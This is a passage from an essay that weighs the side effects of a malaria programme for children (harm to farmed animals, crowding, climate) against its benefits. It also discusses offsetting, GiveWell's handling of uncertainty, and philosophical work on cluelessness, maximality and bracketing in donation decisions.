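A GiveWell employee, speaking personally, replied more bluntly to Grilo's 2024 post. He said he would reject any moral weight for animals that made it bad to save children from dying. He admitted that he had no tight philosophical defence of this, and expected any explanation GiveWell published to be just as short and unsatisfying. He added that, as an Indian, he would never believe the world would be better if the children around him were dead.

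Another commenter called this motivated reasoning, because it starts from the answer and works back to the premises. But philosophers often reject a theory because of what it implies. Many reject the total view, for example, because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Someone can reasonably be more confident that it is good to save a child than that a number like 0.332 is correct.

The reply works better against moral claims than against factual ones, because how much a chicken suffers doesn't depend on whether the answer is convenient. Someone sure that the conclusion is false still has to say which premise is wrong. Several premises are questionable for Nigeria, such as the one about farmed shrimp and the assumption that village hens live like broilers, but fewer are questionable for the United States.

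On Grilo's figures, a year of life for the average person in the world does nearly seven times as much harm to farmed animals as a year of life in Nigeria, so it is odd that people mostly raise the problem about aid to Africa. A commenter on *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* asked for a good reason not to apply the argument to rescuing drowning strangers or voting for laws that save lives. Without such a reason, a person who accepts the argument should also welcome deaths from exploding toasters and from hospitals turning away emergencies.

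Someone who would never treat a neighbour's diet as a reason not to call an ambulance probably doesn't believe the argument's premises, and should be wary of applying them only to people far away. This inconsistency doesn't prove the argument wrong, and Plant avoids it by using a rich country as the main example.

### Paying to offset the harm

A donor could save the children and also pay to reduce animal suffering elsewhere. Grilo estimates that a dollar does as much good as 1.67 years of healthy human life if given to campaigns for better treatment of chickens raised for meat, and 4.59 years if given to campaigns against cages for laying hens. At those rates, offsetting all the harm in Grilo's 2024 estimate for Nigeria would cost $1,500 to $4,100 for the whole malaria programme, at most about 1% of its $400,000 budget.

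The estimated cost of offsetting the harm to chickens is probably too low, because it assumes companies will keep their promises to treat chickens better. But it doesn't depend much on how much chickens matter. If their welfare range is a tenth of what Grilo assumed, the harm to chickens and the benefit of the campaigns both fall by nine tenths, so the cost stays the same.

Plant objects to this kind of offsetting because the campaigns help different chickens from the ones that suffer, and because most people wouldn't accept torture even if the torturer gave enough to Amnesty International to offset it. For someone who cares only about the total good, the donation also can't make the rescue any better, because it is a separate act. If it is worth making, it is worth making whether or not the child survives.

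The torture comparison seems unfair to a donor who is trying to save a child and harms no animal directly. The other objection is sound, but it also weakens the case against saving lives. On Grilo's figures, giving the $400,000 to broiler campaigns would help animals about a hundred times as much as withholding it from the malaria programme. Someone who believes those figures has a strong reason to fund the campaigns, but would help animals very little by letting the children die.

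## Combining the estimates and deciding under uncertainty

Most of the malaria programme's side effects on incomes, climate and farm animals come from the extra people who are alive because of it. Someone who takes each estimate from a different study can easily assume fifty extra people in one place and a hundred in another. The safest way to combine the estimates is to settle on one population figure and use it everywhere:

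added person-years = 100 × 65 × (1 − r)

Here r is the replacement ratio. At 0.5 the programme adds 3,250 person-years before counting descendants, and at 1 it adds none. For someone who gives no weight to births that don't happen, the full calculation is:

value = 12,700 + gains to treated children + added person-years × (ideas − crowding − climate − animals)

"Crowding" is the income other people lose when more people share the same land and capital. Each term in the last bracket is measured in units per added person-year.

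On the total view, the population figure already includes the saved children and subtracts the births that don't happen, so the 12,700 has to come out. Dividing 12,700 units by the children's 6,500 years gives about 1.95 units for a year of life, and the calculation becomes:

value = gains to treated children + added person-years × (1.95 + ideas − crowding − climate − animals)

At full replacement, the last term in both formulas is close to zero. This removes nearly all of the harm from feeding extra people and nearly all of the benefit on the total view. Someone who ignores missing births still counts the full 12,700 for the children saved. The gains to the other treated children remain, as does any harm from the extra meat they buy when they earn more.

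On the total view, less replacement makes the programme better if an added year of life does more good than harm, and worse if it does more harm than good. We can't learn which is true from a better estimate of r.

Several of the earlier estimates overlap. The crowding figure already includes the household's costs, and the dollar cost of carbon already includes deaths from heat, so household costs and heat deaths should not be subtracted separately. The weight of 127 may already include parents' grief. It also already includes a discount for infants, so anyone who prefers a different account of death should replace the 127 instead of discounting it again.

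### Three versions of the total

The first two columns below give no weight to missing births and cover only the saved children's own lifetimes. The third uses the total view, includes a century of descendants under the gradual fertility path, and assumes that every Nigerian chicken is a broiler in a crowded shed. All figures are units of value per hundred deaths averted, with ranges in brackets.

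| | High-fertility country (Nigeria) | Low-fertility country | Nigeria, total view, heavy weight on animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement ratio | 0.5 | 1 (0.9 to 1) | 0.5 |
| Added person-years | 3,250 | 0 (0 to 650) | 12,000 |
| Human lives | 12,700 | 12,700 | 23,400 |
| Treated children's higher earnings, less harm from the meat they buy | 4,000 (300 to 8,500) | 4,000 (300 to 8,500) | 1,000 (300 to 2,100) |
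| New ideas | 200 (0 to 300) | 0 | 600 (0 to 5,500) |
| Crowding | −1,600 (−3,700 to −700) | 0 (−700 to 0) | −5,800 (−13,700 to −2,400) |
| Climate | −600 (−1,300 to −200) | 0 (−300 to 0) | −4,100 (−8,900 to −600) |
| Animals farmed for the extra people | −2,900 (−15,700 to 0) | 0 (−7,700 to 0) | −28,000 (−58,000 to −10,700) |
| Total | 11,800 (−7,700 to 20,600) | 16,700 (4,300 to 21,200) | −12,900 (−56,900 to 17,300) |
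| Harm to these animals that would bring the total down to GiveWell's bar of 7,200 | 7,500 | 9,500 | 7,900 |
| Harm to these animals that would bring the total to zero | 14,700 | 16,700 | 15,100 |

The ranges for the totals are too wide because they assume that every input is wrong in the same direction. The low-fertility column also assumes that averting a death costs the same as in Nigeria. It probably costs more, since countries with small families usually have fewer child deaths left to prevent.

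Few of these entries are direct measurements. Researchers have tested the medicine in good trials, and statisticians track emissions per person. Researchers have also measured replacement, the effect of malaria on earnings and the effect of population on incomes, but mostly in other countries or decades, so applying the results to northern Nigeria involves a guess. What the survivors will eat in 2070, how much a chicken suffers and how many new ideas the survivors will have are entirely guesses. The 127 units and the weight on missing births are moral choices that no study can settle.

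The replacement ratio hardly matters in the first column. Even if no parents replaced a lost child, the total would be about 6,900, just under the bar. The account of death matters far more. If a one-year-old's death has the low weight that the time-relative interest account gives it with full connection at 15, the total falls from 11,800 to about 300.

The zeros in the second column understate how much the replacement ratio matters. India has small families, and by Grilo's 2024 figures, the harm to farmed animals there is 5.17 times the benefit of a year of human life. The programme would then fall to the bar at a replacement ratio of about 0.88 and do net harm below about 0.8, so an estimate of "close to 1" isn't precise enough where people eat a lot of factory-farmed meat.

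When to stop counting matters just as much. If the first column included the descendants' effects on other people and animals, but still gave no weight to the descendants' own lives, the total would be about −3,300. Stopping after one generation is reasonable if nobody can predict farming in the 2110s, but it still needs a defence because it counts a possibly large harm as zero.

### Errors that change the verdict

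With the inputs in the first column, a supporter who adds only the benefits gets 16,900 units, and a critic who subtracts only the harms gets 7,600. Both can cite respectable evidence for every step. If the side effects on a list all raise the estimate or all lower it, the list may have left some out.

A second error is to correct the estimate for one programme but not for the alternatives. In the first column, each added person-year harms other people and animals by about 1.5 units. If that counts against malaria medicine, it should count in favour of contraception, which prevents people from existing. Over 65 years, the avoided harm comes to nearly 100 units for each person who never exists, compared with the 14 units of benefit in GiveWell's estimate. The estimate for cash needs correcting too. On the highest estimate of the harm from extra meat, the $400,000 given as cash would be worth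 about 300 units instead of 1,200.

GiveWell's bar is also uncorrected. Many programmes near it save young children in similar countries, and the same corrections would change their scores too. A malaria programme that drops from 12,700 to 7,000 may therefore still be one of the best ways to save lives, even though it seems to fall below the bar.

Some people turn each side effect into a percentage discount and apply the discounts one after another. Suppose the effects on crowding, climate and animals each offset 40% of the 12,700 units of benefit. Multiplying 12,700 by 0.6 three times leaves a benefit of about 2,700 units, but subtracting the three losses gives a net harm of about 2,500. If each discount is below 100%, multiplying can never show that a programme does net harm, even when the losses add up to more than the benefit.

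Multiplying by a factor is right when the factor changes all the other effects in proportion. If another funder would have paid for a third of the medicine anyway, a donor's money does a third less good and a third less harm, because a third of the extra people would have existed without the donor.

### How GiveWell deals with uncertainty

Leaving an effect out also makes an estimate look more certain than it is. In December 2023, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gave the example of a bed-net campaign in Uganda. GiveWell's best guess was that the campaign did 18 times as much good as cash transfers, with a 25th percentile of 7 times and a 75th of 27 times. Those percentiles reflect only GiveWell's doubts about the effects in its model, so the range would be just as narrow if the missing effects were very large.

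GiveWell wrote this partly in reply to Noah Haber, who had won a prize in its contest for criticism. Haber was worried about the optimizer's curse. An evaluator who compares many noisy estimates and funds the highest will tend to pick programmes whose estimates are too high. Haber suggested running simulations and ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile, instead of the best guess.

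GiveWell prefers to correct each input before putting it into the model. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87%, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. It accepts the results of the seasonal malaria medicine trials with little or no adjustment. Applying Haber's rule on top of these corrections would penalise doubtful programmes twice.

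That is a good answer where GiveWell has made the cuts, but GiveWell admits it hasn't always made them. To allow for mosquitoes that resist insecticide, it had reduced the value of bed nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The tests behind those figures were so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%.

Neither method helps with effects that are missing from the model. GiveWell acknowledges this, and says it also considers expert opinion, a charity's track record and whether the case for a grant makes intuitive sense. GiveWell might learn from these checks that a programme won't work as planned, but it is much less likely to learn that a working programme also leads to more chicken farming, because malaria experts and charity managers have little reason to know about that.

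Haber's rule would probably steer a donor away from deworming. It would matter less for the Ugandan nets, which even at the 25th percentile did seven times as much good as cash. If the simulations included the side effects in the table, a cautious donor would have more reason to choose programmes that improve lives without adding people.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

The table includes only the effects that researchers have thought to estimate. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that an act's consequences continue for as long as there are people, and that we know almost nothing about most of them. If so, nobody can say which acts have the best consequences. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a priest's story about a colleague, Johann Kühberger, who once pulled a drowning boy out of the Danube and said the boy was Adolf Hitler.

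An act's effects don't necessarily fade over time. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that even helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child it is. Everything that child does is then partly a result of that help. These effects won't all cancel out. If an act has n independent effects that are equally likely to be good or bad, their typical combined size grows with the square root of n.

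Greaves argues that this kind of ignorance shouldn't trouble decision-makers. A child saved from malaria might grow up to start a war, but if that child dies, another might equally well start one. When we have no reason to think either possibility more likely, the two cancel in expectation, even though the actual consequences won't.

Lenman doubted that ignorance could justify equal probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the covers. If the options are "red" and "not red", the probability of a red cover seems to be one half, but if you list ten colours, it seems to be one tenth. Greaves accepts that treating all unknown possibilities as equally likely leads to contradictions, but thinks doing so is still right in clear cases, such as a coin you know nothing about. The stories about the two children seem similarly clear, because each has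 an exact counterpart. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction between such cases and harder ones fails.

In harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Her example is bed nets. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

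Most of the side effects in the table aren't symmetric. A larger population will probably emit more carbon, and commercial chickens probably suffer, so both have a likely direction though their size is uncertain. The effect on insects and the value of a larger population in the distant future are better examples of complex cluelessness. For insects, there is some evidence about how land clearing changes their numbers but hardly any about whether their lives are good.

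### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Mogensen argues that evidence this poor doesn't justify one exact probability for each outcome. A reasonable person should instead keep a set of probability estimates that fit the evidence. Under a rule called maximality, this person is required to prefer one act to another only if the first has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set.

Mogensen applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, an American charity that spends about $7,500 on each wish it grants to a seriously ill child. Saving a life looks far better than granting a wish, but a larger population could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and on the total view even a tiny change in that risk would outweigh everything else. If at least one reasonable estimate favours Make-A-Wish, a donor who only wants to do the most good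 may choose either charity.

In this comparison, maximality only removes the donor's obligation to choose malaria prevention. It doesn't require the donor to switch to Make-A-Wish, because some reasonable estimates still favour malaria prevention. It also doesn't show that Make-A-Wish is as good as malaria prevention, and Mogensen suspects that the usual view is right.

Maximality also has an odd result when someone makes several choices. Suppose you have no clear idea whether some claim is true. One bet pays $15 if it is false and loses $10 if it is true, and another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but under maximality you may turn down each bet, because each has an expected loss on some reasonable estimate of the claim's probability. Mogensen acknowledges this problem but thinks the rival rules have problems at least as serious.

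Mogensen also notes that someone who worries about population growth has better options than Make-A-Wish, such as family planning, if it works and does no other harm. The same applies to someone who worries about chickens. Such concerns are often a stronger reason to fund a different programme than to doubt the original one.

### Relying on best guesses

A simpler response is to choose the most reasonable probabilities one can and take the act with the highest expected value. A donor can't avoid the uncertainty by keeping the money, because that is also a choice with unknown effects. Greaves observes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves good reasons on both sides and no exact way to weigh them, and most people manage to decide.

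Suppose a donor thinks that either the first or the third column of the table is right. The malaria programme has a positive expected value if the third column's chance of being right is below about 48%, and it clears GiveWell's bar if that chance is below about 19%. A donor who gives that column a 10% chance should fund the programme, and one who gives it 60% shouldn't. The calculation assumes that a unit means the same thing on both moral views, which many philosophers doubt.

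Best guesses work much less well when an effect is huge and nobody knows whether it is good or bad. In one of Grilo's estimates, the effect on insects is about 500 times the effect on the person saved, and could go either way. If good and bad are equally likely, the expected effect on insects is zero. A 51% chance that the effect is good adds about ten times the benefit to the person saved, and a 49% chance subtracts the same amount. Nobody can tell 49% from 51% on such a question, so the result depends on a probability that no evidence supports.

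It seems reasonable to rely on best guesses about the effects on incomes, climate and commercial chicken farming, where better evidence would improve them. A donor who relied on best guesses about insects and the far future would be choosing mostly at random.

### Setting the unknown effects aside

Many people would leave out the effects they can't assess. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues try to turn this into a precise rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). In their example, a malaria donation gives one child a benefit of 10, and granting a wish gives another child a benefit of 1. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of resources running out is 30% after the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% after the malaria donation.

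The wish then has an expected value of 6, and the malaria donation has one somewhere between −60 and 15, so neither choice is clearly better. But if the donor leaves out the future people, the malaria donation is better, at 10 against 1 for the wish.

Kollin and colleagues consider two versions of the rule. In the bottom-up version, the donor ignores each individual for whom it is unclear which choice is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, the donor looks for the largest groups for which one choice is clearly better, or the two are clearly equal. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can lead the donor to a choice that is certain to do less good in total.

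The table gives their example, in which the donor has no idea how likely the event is. The three numbers in each cell are the benefits to three people.

| Choice | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

B produces a total of 20 whatever happens, and A produces 11. But it is unclear which choice is better for the second or third person, so the bottom-up rule counts only the effect on the first person and ranks A higher.

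*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, accepts this result because the first person can object to B and neither of the others can object to A. That would be a good reason if the donor owed each person a justification, but it seems a poor reason for a donor who wants to do the most good to give up nine units for certain.

Both versions can also produce circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues propose further rules to stop a donor from following these rankings through a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

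The rule is harder to apply to real programmes. The malaria donation changes who will exist, and it is unclear how to compare two choices for someone who exists under only one of them. Kollin and colleagues suggest that the donor could compare effects on regions of space and time instead of individuals. But the saved children live among the insects whose welfare is so uncertain, so unless the regions are very small, a donor who sets aside the insects would have to set aside the children too. Impartial Partially avoids this by treating individuals as the basic units, but it then has to compare choices for individuals who exist under only one of them.

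A donor who uses bracketing still counts deaths from extra heat and, if commercial chickens clearly have bad lives, the harm to them. The donor leaves out effects on insects, and perhaps on village hens. This would support stopping near the first column of the table and restore the case for malaria medicine over Make-A-Wish. It wouldn't settle the choice between malaria medicine and campaigns for better treatment of chickens, because both have clear benefits in the near future.

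### Whether healthy people make the future better

The philosopher Richard Chappell suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a healthy person in a reasonably functional society will usually do other people some good. Some of that good, such as economic growth, may build on itself for generations. A chicken spared a painful life won't pass on the benefit in this way. So someone who cares mainly about the far future has a reason to favour human health over animal welfare, even if animal charities prevent more suffering per dollar now.

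Chappell allows for exceptions. The presumption may fail in a badly dysfunctional society, and work on animals could have large lasting effects if it led to cheap lab-grown meat or changed people's values. He describes the presumption as a broad intuition and would like someone to investigate it properly.

The evidence on incomes supports part of the presumption. Children who escape malaria seem to earn more as adults, and the programme treats about 57,000 children. The case for the fifty or so extra people is weaker. On the estimates in the first column, their new ideas are worth 200 units to others, while crowding and climate damage do 2,200 units of harm. If they contributed as many ideas as the average person in the world, the gain would be about 1,500, still less than the harm. Their descendants might do better, but the presumption was supposed to help with distant effects of that kind.

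So the presumption makes more sense for improvements in health than for increases in population. It could lead a donor to choose a programme that improves children's development over one that saves the same number of lives without that benefit. It is a weaker reason to choose malaria medicine over research or education, which are meant to produce lasting benefits directly.

### Splitting the money

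Donors who doubt that they are doing good often give less. Greaves describes people who give something in case it helps but limit the amount in case it is wasted or harmful. Giving less reduces the possible harm and the possible good by the same proportion, so it doesn't make the donation better per dollar.

Splitting a donation across several causes makes sense for donors who want to avoid a bad result on any moral view they take seriously. Donors who want the highest expected value should instead give everything to the best option, unless the donation is so large that extra money there would do less good than it would elsewhere.

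Splitting a donation between malaria medicine and campaigns for better treatment of broiler chickens can work because the two do well under different assumptions. Malaria medicine looks good if animals matter little (the first column of the table) and bad if they matter a lot (the third column). The chicken campaigns are nearly worthless in the first case and extremely valuable in the second. On Grilo's figures, about $3,400 for the campaigns would make up for the whole loss of 12,900 units in the third column. A donor with $400,000 could spend that much on the campaigns and the rest on malaria medicine. This would do about 99% as much good as spending everything on malaria medicine if animals matter little, and roughly no net harm if they matter a lot.

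A donor who judges each grant separately could reject both, just as someone following maximality could turn down both bets. The package is only as reliable as Grilo's estimates of the harm and of what the campaigns achieve. It also can't address every worry, since nobody yet knows what a donor could fund that would reliably help insects.
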